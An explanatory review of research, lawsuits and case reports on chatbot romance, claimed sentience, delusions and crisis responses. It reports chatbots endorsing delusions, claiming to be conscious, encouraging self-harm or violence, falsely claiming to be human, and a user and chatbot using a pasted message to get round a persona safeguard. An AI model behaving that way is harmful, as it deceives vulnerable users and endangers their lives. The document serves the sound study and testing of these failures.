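Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues looked for volunteers through a survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them emotionally. They kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking, so the study cannot show how common delusions are among chatbot users.

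The logs contain 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person exchanged more than 121,000 messages with chatbots in 583 days. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o (81%) or GPT-5 (12%), both from OpenAI. Most of these conversations therefore took place in a general assistant rather than a companion app.

To analyse the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and rated how well each code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as a match at 7 or above, and those about harm at 9 or above.

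The researchers then judged 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, and Gemini's labels matched their majority verdict 78% of the time. Most of the errors were false alarms, and accuracy varied widely between codes. The researchers agreed with 11 of the 12 labels for a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but with only three of ten for a chatbot encouraging or helping with violence, and three of ten for self-harm. The study's figures on romance are therefore more reliable than its figures on encouragement of harm.

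### Romance, claimed sentience and long conversations

Moore and colleagues say in one passage that all 19 participants expressed romantic interest in a chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The difference is explained by their table of counts, in which 15 people sent at least five romantic messages and the other four sent fewer. Fifteen is the safer figure because Gemini labelled the messages, and the researchers rejected three of the 12 user messages they checked that it had labelled romantic. Someone with only one or two messages labelled romantic may not have sent any.

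Romance was also concentrated in the largest logs. Chatbots sent about 45,000 romantic messages, more than a fifth of their total, but the romantic share averaged only 9% across participants. A few very long relationships therefore strongly influence any result that pools all the messages.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot usually responded in kind. The odds that it expressed romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the normal level, and the odds that it claimed or implied sentience were 3.9 times normal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can rise faster than the chance itself. For example, when a chance doubles from one in three to two in three, the odds quadruple.

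Part of the link between romance and claimed sentience comes from how the codes are defined. The sentience code covers any message in which a chatbot attributes feelings to itself, and the codebook gives "I love you" as an example. A message returning a user's love would often match both codes, even in role-play. Some chatbots went much further and claimed to have become conscious, but the 3.9 figure includes both those claims and ordinary declarations of love.

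Conversations also continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

These figures show that romance appears in conversations about twice as long as others, but the method cannot establish that romance keeps people talking. Moore and colleagues counted the messages that followed a romantic message and adjusted for how far through the conversation it appeared, so the difference they found is mainly one of total length. Halfway through a conversation of 400 messages, 200 remain, and halfway through one of 200, 100 remain, whatever made the first conversation longer. The result could look the same if long conversations led to romance. Moore and colleagues say that romance could be either a cause or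 a result of excessive use.

Kirk's randomised trials, described earlier, are better evidence than the logs that a chatbot's warmth increases attachment. In the logs of people who came to harm, affection and claims of having feelings were often part of very long conversations.

### Fewer delusions just after romantic messages

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the user expressed a delusion were about 0.4 times the normal level. If romance led directly to delusions, those odds should have been higher than normal.

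The definitions also explain some of this. The code for users' delusions excludes sexual role-play unless the user explicitly endorses a false belief, such as that the chatbot is sentient. Messages that only imply the chatbot has feelings have a separate code. A long erotic scene could therefore have many messages coded as romantic and none coded as delusional, even if the user had come to believe the character was real.

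The comparison also mixes different kinds of people. Moore and colleagues noticed when reading the logs that some participants had a platonic bond with the chatbot and believed they were discovering fantastical technologies together, while others had romantic and erotic relationships with it. If the first group expressed delusions in message after message, romantic messages would seem less delusional by comparison, because they mostly came from the second group.

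Finally, three messages is a very short time. A woman who tells a chatbot she loves it may take weeks to conclude that its maker is holding it captive. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often the same person expressed delusions in the weeks before and after a romance began. The 0.4 is evidence against the idea that romance immediately triggers delusions, but romance could still contribute to them slowly.

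### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 about violence towards others. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the rates below describe only a few relationships.

After suicidal messages, chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. They discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases and did neither in the other 43.6%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but left most of the chatbots' replies to Gemini. When Gemini flagged such encouragement in the validation sample, it was right only three times in ten, so several of the seven cases could be false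 alarms. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The results for violence are less clear because the paper gives two rates for how often chatbots encouraged it. In one passage, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. In another, they encouraged it in 33.3% and discouraged it in 16.7%. The 17% may be the discouragement figure in the wrong place, but the paper's message counts neither confirm nor rule this out. Both rates also depend on a code that produced many false alarms.

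In one exchange, a chatbot stayed within the story of a romance while a user threatened real people. The man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate".

Moore and colleagues did not compare how chatbots responded to crises in romantic conversations and in other conversations, so their results do not show whether chatbots handle a crisis worse when playing a lover.

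### How romance might feed a delusion

Moore and colleagues think, from their reading of the logs, that romantic bonds and beliefs about sentience came before other delusions. The table shows one path that fits this view. The logs contain examples of every step, but the links between steps are mostly inferences.

| Step | What the logs contain | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot returns the user's affection | Chatbots often expressed romantic interest soon after users did | The replies strengthened the user's love |
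| The chatbot claims to have feelings or be conscious | Such claims were more common after romantic messages, partly by definition | The claims caused the user to believe in a conscious partner |
| The user fears losing the partner and guards the bond | Users worried that companies would erase "their" chatbot, and used rituals and coded messages to preserve it | Romance made the fear or secrecy stronger |
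| The user turns against anyone who seems to threaten the bond | One man threatened an AI company's staff after deciding they had killed his AI girlfriend | The earlier steps led to the threat |

Romantic attachment to a chatbot can develop in conversations that began for another purpose. One participant was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, became attached to a recurring character and asked the chatbot to play it. After the chatbot wrote love letters, the participant developed romantic feelings for it. Another participant began by asking for career advice, but the conversations turned to spirituality and romance, and the participant planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters.

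In a third log, repeated sexual role-play led the user to ask for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The user then pasted the message into one conversation after another. The chatbot said the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a form of consciousness. A safeguard that interrupted the persona became an obstacle for the user and chatbot to overcome together, and the chatbot presented overcoming it as evidence that it was alive.

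Other participants had delusions that had little to do with romance. Nine of the 19 logs featured pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One user came to believe that a chatbot was being "tormented", and the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others wanted to suppress. The summary of that log includes the same themes of captivity and threat but does not mention romance, so a rule against romance alone would not have covered it.

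### Who influences whom

The path also requires chatbots to influence users rather than simply echo them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion* with logs from the same 19 people. They labelled each message as delusional or not and built a statistical model of how earlier messages predicted later ones.

In the model, each delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn. Four separate totals track how the chatbot's messages predict the user's, how the user's predict the chatbot's, and how each side's messages predict that side's later ones. The model estimates how strong each influence is and how quickly it fades.

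A statistical model in which chatbots could influence users fitted the logs much better than one in which only users could influence chatbots. A user's delusional message strongly predicted a delusional reply, but half of this influence faded in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Because the chatbot's delusional messages often came close together, this influence accumulated and, on average, roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would send another. Its accumulated influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about half.

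Mehta and colleagues call this evidence of a feedback loop, but they also explain why it doesn't prove causation. They used a form of Granger causality, which tests whether data on one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. A third factor can produce the same pattern. If a user hasn't slept for two nights, their messages may become more delusional as the night goes on, and the chatbot's elaborate replies may reflect the change before the user states it outright. The labels also cover only what people wrote, so they don't measure how firmly people believed it.

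The study did not examine romance separately, but its result suggests a particular risk for romantic personas. A user who wants the same lover every evening wants the chatbot to play a consistent character. If that character once says it is conscious and trapped, the chatbot may have to repeat the claim to stay in character. A safeguard would then have to help the chatbot retract its own earlier claims as well as reject the user's false beliefs.

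### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of these conversations involved GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would do better. The researchers chose 589 excerpts from 18 participants' logs, most of them about 20 messages long, with a set for each of 16 behaviours. They had other models write the chatbot's next reply after each excerpt, then used a language model to judge how often the new replies showed the behaviour being tested.

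| Model | Expressed romantic interest | Claimed or implied sentience | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 90.8% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.0% | 45.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 13.9% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.1% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 50.2% | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 66.2% | 62.3% | 37.4% |

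The original rates are high because the researchers selected excerpts in which the chatbot had shown the behaviour. Even GPT-4o did much better when they retested it, so its retest results are a fairer baseline for the newer models. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.4 was a great improvement, while Grok 4.20 was more romantic and endorsed more delusions. Companies have released stronger models since, but the differences show that neither behaviour is unavoidable in a capable chatbot.

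GPT-5.4's results also suggest that a company can reduce one behaviour much further than another. It still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies to the romantic excerpts, but endorsed delusions in only about one in 80 replies to the delusional ones. A chatbot might therefore be able to play a lover without confirming false beliefs, but the test cannot establish this for a single relationship, because the two rates come from different excerpts and the romantic ones came from only six people.

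In some excerpts, models justified what they wrote as fiction. Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote in a reasoning trace that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. That reasoning is dangerous if the user no longer treats the story as fiction.

GPT-5.4 behaved worse in longer conversations. With each additional 100 messages of history, relationship behaviours, which included romantic and platonic affection, rose by about six percentage points and delusional behaviours by about four. When Moore and colleagues added 350 messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The added messages came from the original chatbots, so a newer model might not have let the conversation reach that point. But anyone in a continuing romance with a chatbot will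 build up a long history, and a safeguard that works in a short test may weaken as it grows.

### The recommendation against romantic interest

In their study of the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots neither express romantic or platonic interest in users nor misrepresent themselves as sentient. They acknowledge that such messages can be used safely, for example in fiction, but note that one participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

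The case for restricting chatbots' claims of sentience is the strongest. Almost every participant received at least five messages containing such claims, human judges usually agreed on which messages contained them, and the claims were false or unsupported. A company can also prohibit sincere claims of consciousness without removing much that users need from a general assistant.

The case for restricting platonic warmth is much weaker. Human judges barely agreed on which chatbot messages expressed it, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A ban broad enough to cover it might also remove encouragement that helps some lonely or distressed users.

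The study measured romance fairly well but, like Shen and colleagues' study of addiction, had no comparison group of unharmed users. Such a group would be hard to recruit, because people with no grievance to report would have to share their private logs. Still, researchers would learn much more from that comparison than from another collection of harmed users.

The proposed rule would still allow a chatbot to write erotica, such as a sex scene between two strangers. It would prohibit the chatbot from engaging in erotic role-play with the user or saying "I love you" to them, even in a non-sexual conversation.

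The logs also cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had officially allowed erotica. OpenAI restricted it in ChatGPT during this period, but some participants still engaged in romantic and erotic role-play with chatbots. The restriction may have prevented other such relationships, which would not appear in the logs. Allowing erotica could make these relationships more common, or it could make them safer if the company monitored them instead of leaving users to find ways around a ban.

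### Deaths, a lawsuit and a conviction

The most detailed public account of a chatbot romance that ended in the user's death comes from a lawsuit, and much of it is allegation. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026.

Gavalas named the chatbot Xia and called it his wife. According to Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*, it called him "my king" and described their connection as "a love built for eternity". The article adds that he reportedly had no documented history of mental health problems. Fortune (2026) reports that he used a version of Gemini with a synthetic voice. According to the complaint, he came to believe that his AI wife was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and he went to the area in tactical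 gear.

The complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced him that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity" and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. After the mission at the airport failed, the complaint says, the chatbot urged him to kill himself as a way for the couple to be together. When he said he was afraid of dying, it replied, "[Y]ou are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive," according to CBS News.

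If the allegations are accurate, the case contains every step of the path from returned affection to hostility. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) also reports the allegation that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". The quoted messages are stronger evidence than such claims about Google's motives. But a complaint presents only one side, and the family's lawyers chose which messages to quote.

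Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a user a hotline number in one message and play his wife in the next. If that happened, the disclosures and referrals worked as designed but didn't protect him, because they didn't end the fiction. A different safeguard would suspend the persona at the first clear sign of danger.

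In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the claims are about what the chatbot wrote, not about a defective product, and that they raise free-speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A ruling could settle whether this kind of claim may proceed and still leave open whether Gemini caused the death.

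Reuters reported in 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. A Meta chatbot persona called Big sis Billie flirted with him, assured him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and later died of his injuries. The fall was an accident, and he may not have been delusional in the clinical sense, since the chatbot had told him it was human. Age assurance would not have helped him, but a truthful answer when he asked whether it was real might have.

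On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika companion called Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it responded with approval. He pleaded guilty to offences that included one under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a British court sentenced him to nine years.

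The court accepted that Chail had been psychotic, but the judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic. His conviction establishes what he did and intended, but not that Sarai gave him the idea or that he would have stayed at home without the chatbot. The messages do show that a companion chatbot encouraged a user who had described himself as an assassin. That was a failure whether or not it changed what he did.

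A chatbot can also feed a romantic delusion without acting as the user's partner. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old in Los Angeles who went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came. The article presents her experience as one of several delusions among ChatGPT users. Banning chatbots from expressing love for their users would not stop them from encouraging belief in a human soulmate, so reality checks also have to cover what chatbots say about other people.

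One well-documented case can prove that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it occurs, because people who end a chatbot romance without trouble do not appear in court. Lawsuits are an especially uneven sample because they require a relative willing to sue, surviving messages and a company worth suing. Reporters are also more likely to cover a chatbot that played the role of a user's wife than a spreadsheet assistant that confirmed a user's false belief.

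### Psychiatric case reports and patient records

Psychiatrists can record a patient's earlier illness, drugs, sleep and response to treatment, details that chat logs often omit. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises 35 sources on chatbots and psychiatric harm. These sources, which the paper calls cases, include opinion pieces and studies of many people, so 35 is not a count of patients.

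In a case report, Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. The belief emerged after about two sleepless nights of intensive conversations with GPT-4o, which told her, "you're not crazy". She had depression and anxiety and was using stimulants. She needed hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication, and her symptoms returned after she stopped the medication and kept using AI.

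This patient's delusion grew out of a bond with a relative, not a romance with the chatbot, so a detector that looked only for romance or sex would have missed it. Lack of sleep and stimulants can contribute to psychosis without any chatbot, so the report cannot show how much each factor mattered. It does support safeguards that respond to sleepless nights and to a user's growing conviction, whatever the topic.

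Palaniyappan and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man with first-episode psychosis whose main confidant was a chatbot called Noah. He called it the only person who understood him and talked to it for several hours a day. The chatbot supported his fear of medication by telling him that all chemicals were poisons, and he stopped taking his antipsychotic. His illness at first appeared resistant to treatment. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and chatbot use, and helped him rebuild contact with people.

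Tests for suicidal messages would miss the danger in his case, because a chatbot can cause serious harm by turning an attached user against treatment even if neither of them mentions death. The relationship does not appear to have been romantic, but a chatbot playing a lover might be at least as persuasive if it urged someone to stop their medication. The doctors changed several things at once, so the report cannot show how much of his recovery came from the injection and how much from relying less on Noah.

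Patient records can include cases that nobody published individually. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched a large psychiatric service's notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Their median age was 28, and 39% were female. Delusions were the most common problem. Others included suicidal thoughts or self-harm, eating disorders, mania and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

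Some chatbot replies seemed to strengthen patients' delusions or manic ideas. Other patients used chatbots to seek constant reassurance, restrict calories or find information about suicide methods. These patterns call for different safeguards. Someone who asks the same anxious question 50 times a day may need a limit on reassurance, while someone with a delusion needs a chatbot that does not confirm it.

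The 38 patients are not a complete count or a rate. Some cases may be missing because psychiatrists didn't ask about chatbots or patients were embarrassed to mention them, especially if the conversations were sexual. On the other hand, some of the 38 may have turned to chatbots because they were already becoming ill, which the notes would not always show.

Abesadze and colleagues' summary of the Danish study does not separate romantic or erotic use from other use, so it cannot show whether those patients needed stronger protections. Psychiatrists could help answer that by asking patients what role the chatbot played, whether it claimed to have feelings, whether the conversations were sexual, and which of these began before the first symptoms.

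## Simulated conversations with users in crisis

In a simulation, researchers can send the same invented suicidal user to every chatbot they test and compare the replies. Chat logs don't allow this comparison, because each person in them talked to particular chatbots in their own way. In simulated tests, companion apps have responded to suicidal users far worse than most general assistants. But the largest of these comparisons included no romantic persona or adult mode, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is related to allowing romance or sex.

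### How a simulated crisis works

Researchers write a profile of an imaginary user, such as a lonely widow who thinks about death at night. One language model plays her, using the profile and the conversation so far to write each message to the chatbot under test. The exchange continues for a set number of turns. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and marks each of the chatbot's replies against a list of harmful and helpful behaviours.

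Some researchers write the user's messages in advance instead. Every chatbot receives the same words, but the user cannot react to the replies. For example, a chatbot may persuade a woman to call her sister, but her next message may still say that she has nobody to call. A simulated user who adapts avoids this problem, but two chatbots may then have quite different conversations.

Either method lets researchers test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. But simulated users don't have months of history with the chatbot, and they may describe a suicidal plan more plainly than a frightened or ashamed person would.

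### Eight products and six suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general assistants using a test called MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces, so the results reflect each company's instructions and filters as well as its model.

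The six simulated users were a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. Every product had ten conversations with each version of each user, which made 120 conversations per product. Character.AI counts as three products in this test because the researchers used three of its personas.

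The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, looked for nine harmful behaviours, including agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, presenting suicide as peaceful, shaming the user, claiming to replace professional care, and helping with a plan. One reply could show several.

| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation (rounded) | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully | 17 | 86.7% |
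| Character.AI, friend | 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 10.0% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and general assistants averaged 5.0. Among the general assistants, Grok 4.3 produced as many as the companion app Replika, while the other three averaged about 2.7. Liao and colleagues therefore group Grok with the companion apps, although they tested its default mode and not its companion, Ani. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would not have covered Grok's default mode, one of the worst performers.

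Grok recognised the danger adequately in 85% of conversations, and its failures were mainly in how it responded. When the widow said she sometimes wished God would take her, Grok called the thought "honest, not bad", declined to suggest a doctor and invited her to come back and talk at any hour. Grok would have passed a test that checked only whether it had noticed her distress.

General assistants also referred users to help much more often than companion apps did. They did so in 82.9% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of those about plans, compared with 5.4% and 17.9% for companion apps.

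A safeguard that responds to plain statements of danger should work best once the user describes a plan. As expected, GPT-5.5's harmful behaviours fell from 3.0 to 1.3 per conversation at that stage, but Replika's rose from 6.0 to 18.0. When the widow said she was about to act, Replika replied as if wishing her good night. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit danger, but that alone cannot explain the rise in the companion apps, because the same judge found fewer harmful behaviours in GPT-5.5 and Gemini at that stage.

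The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact counts. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but the validation did not cover the judge's labels on the conversations. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", which was the most common harmful behaviour in companion apps once the user had a plan. Without this behaviour, the averages would fall to about 11 for companion apps and 4 for general assistants, still a large gap. The judge also came from the same company as GPT-5.5 and might favour its style.

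One of the nine behaviours related to dependence is presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships or belittling the people in the user's life. In conversations about suicidal thoughts, the judge found this 2.5 times per conversation in GPT-5.5, about as often as in the three Character.AI personas, compared with 4.0 times in Grok and 0.55 in Claude. A company that tested an adult mode only for crisis referrals would miss this difference.

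### What changing the persona changes

The three Character.AI personas used the same underlying model, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of one feature than comparing Replika with Claude does. The table gives the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation.

| Behaviour | Friend | Bully | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User has suicidal thoughts** | | | |
| Shaming the user | 0.02 | 4.60 | 0.95 |
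| Agreeing with hopeless beliefs | 1.93 | 1.35 | 3.62 |
| All nine behaviours | 10.6 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| **User has a plan** | | | |
| Agreeing with hopeless beliefs | 4.28 | 2.17 | 2.32 |
| Presenting suicide as peaceful or normal | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Endorsing the plan or helping to prepare it | 2.13 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| All nine behaviours | 21.2 | 19.7 | 17.9 |

Before the user had a plan, the friend did the least harm and the bully the most, largely because the bully insulted people. Once the user had a plan, the friend did the most harm of the three. It almost never shamed anyone, but it agreed with users and endorsed their plans about twice as often as the bully did. In one conversation it praised the widow's preparations as practical and considerate.

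Of the three personas, the friend is the closest to a romantic one, and its results suggest that a loving manner could make a crisis more dangerous if the chatbot tries to support the user by agreeing with them. The therapist persona is also a warning, since it sometimes mocked the user, who may have trusted it more because of its title.

The form of the friend's replies may matter as much as their friendliness. The friend often narrated a story in which a character named Marcus listened to the user, and the next scene then used the user's real plan as part of the plot. Character.AI's filter interrupted one such conversation only at the eighteenth turn, and the story then resumed. Erotic role-play often takes the same narrative form, so a filter that stops one message without ending the fiction would have the same weakness there.

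However, the researchers chose only one persona of each kind from the tens of millions on the site. Another friend persona might have behaved better, and a persona's description can contain instructions that its name doesn't reveal. All three personas also did badly, and changing the persona altered the kind of harm more than the amount. This suggests a shared cause, such as the model or Character.AI's safeguards.

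### Recognising distress and acting on it

The gap between noticing a crisis and responding well to it also appears in the best general models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models using 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the user's messages. Most conversations had three user messages, and the rest had one. For each conversation, the clinicians also approved a list of things a good reply should do and weighted each item.

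The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available weight, and the median model earned 71.4%. Reference replies revised by the clinicians earned 98.7%. The median model scored high on avoiding moralising (98.2%) and harmful content (94.5%), but much lower on offering the right resources (70.3%) and calming the situation (46.0%). A chatbot can therefore pass a test that checks only for what it must not write and still give a poor answer.

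Models that met every requirement for recognising the crisis still missed at least one recommended step towards outside help in 35.3% of conversations. This is less serious than it sounds, because the model might have suggested a doctor but left out the particular crisis service that the clinicians wanted. Only 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step offered no route to human help at any point, which is about one in 50 of all the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis.

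DistressBench gives stronger evidence than MIRROR-Eval that its judges can be trusted. Rein and colleagues used a panel of three models and compared its verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. The panel agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. However, longer replies could score better because they had room for more of the listed items, and a person in despair may not be able to take in a long list of advice.

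All the models received a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the results show how well today's models can respond without a persona. An adult mode could be compared with that baseline, but the results don't show whether the same model would score as well while playing a lover.

### Delusions over longer conversations

Delusions usually build up over many messages, so researchers need longer simulations to test for them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which the user's beliefs grow stronger over four stages. The conversations come in pairs on the same theme, one explicit and one implicit. Judges score whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, whether it enables harm and whether it suggests help.

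Moore and colleagues, who replayed real chat logs to newer models, list several other simulated tests. Every model covered in one test reinforced delusions, as did many in another. They note that none of these earlier tests drew on real conversations with chatbots.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) tries to make simulated users more lifelike by modelling each one on a real person's old Reddit posts. These users talk to GPT-5 and two smaller models while the researchers track delusional language from turn to turn. Copying someone's style makes the messages more varied, but forum posts may be a poor guide to how that person would react to a chatbot that declares its love.

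Conversations of 12 to 30 turns are still short compared with those in the logs of harmed users, one of which ran to 5,067 messages. Rein and colleagues published 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, misbehave. They succeeded in 18. Ten conversations involved emotional dependency and ten involved reinforcing psychosis; some involved both.

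That is a high failure rate for a model that passes ordinary refusal tests. But the testers were trying to cause failures, they used only one model, and each label covers a whole conversation, so nobody can tell when the safeguards first failed. The 20 conversations are a reason to test an adult mode over long exchanges, but they can't be used to predict how often it would fail.

### OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance

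In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a measure of whether its models' replies break its rules on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI first tested the models with fixed conversations. It now also uses simulated users who adapt to the replies and try to get the model to break the rules.

The scores below are the share of the model's messages that followed the rules in these simulations. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, which is the safety report a company publishes with a model. It covers the two versions that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August.

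| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Sol broke the rules on emotional reliance in 3.9% of messages, compared with 1.1% for the earlier model, although OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant. These percentages look small because they count messages rather than conversations. If every message had the same risk, independent of the others, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation from Sol, compared with 20% for the earlier model. The real shares are probably lower, because violations tend to occur in the same conversations.

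OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT encourages dependence in normal use. The fall in the self-harm score was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. Either the simulation exaggerated the problem or the online test was not sensitive enough to detect it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI did not publish the online figures or the number of conversations they were based on.

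OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in six tests of how the model treats users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a ban on romantic role-play with minors and a rule, which applies to users of all ages, against encouraging "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships." OpenAI's written rules therefore already treat romance and the encouragement of dependence separately.

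The under-18 tests cannot show whether that separation works for adults, because the model refuses romance with minors. If OpenAI changed its rules for an adult mode to let a persona write "I missed you", a reply that failed the old test might pass the new one. The score could then rise even as the model became more likely to make users attached to it. To compare the two versions, OpenAI would have to score both by the old rules.

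### Could permission for erotica weaken other protections?

A company can allow erotica by removing a filter that sits outside the model, or by training the model further to write good sex scenes without refusing. Removing the filter doesn't change how the model itself responds to suicidal users, at least until the conversation turns sexual. Further training can change the model's responses even on subjects that the new training material never mentions.

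*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested such effects with harmless material. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. The models fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning, whichever set of examples the team used.

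When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety. The damage seems to come from learning something new rather than from fine-tuning itself. Sexual writing might be an especially large change for a model trained to avoid sex. But such a model was probably also trained on a lot of fiction, so the material may be less new to it than its refusals suggest.

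Training for warmth can have similar effects. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on a standard collection of empathetic conversations. Afterward, three complied with more harmful requests, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose compliance rate rose from 40% to 75%. The fourth complied with slightly fewer. Cheung and Yang also cite an earlier experiment in which training on warm replies raised sycophancy by 11 percentage points.

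Cheung and Yang avoided the damage by rewriting a set of training conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Models trained on these conversations complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals did and sounded warmer. It seems a model can learn affection without learning to agree if its examples show someone being kind while holding a boundary. A company preparing a romantic persona could include scenes in which the lover refuses a request or stops the story because the user is in danger.

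Neither study trained a model on sexual content, and both measured compliance with harmful requests rather than replies to suicidal or delusional users. The models were also far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and large companies mix safety examples into their training, which should limit the damage. According to press reports, OpenAI's models trained on sexual content also wrote illegal scenes. That is spillover from one kind of sexual content to another, and the reports don't cover suicide or delusion.

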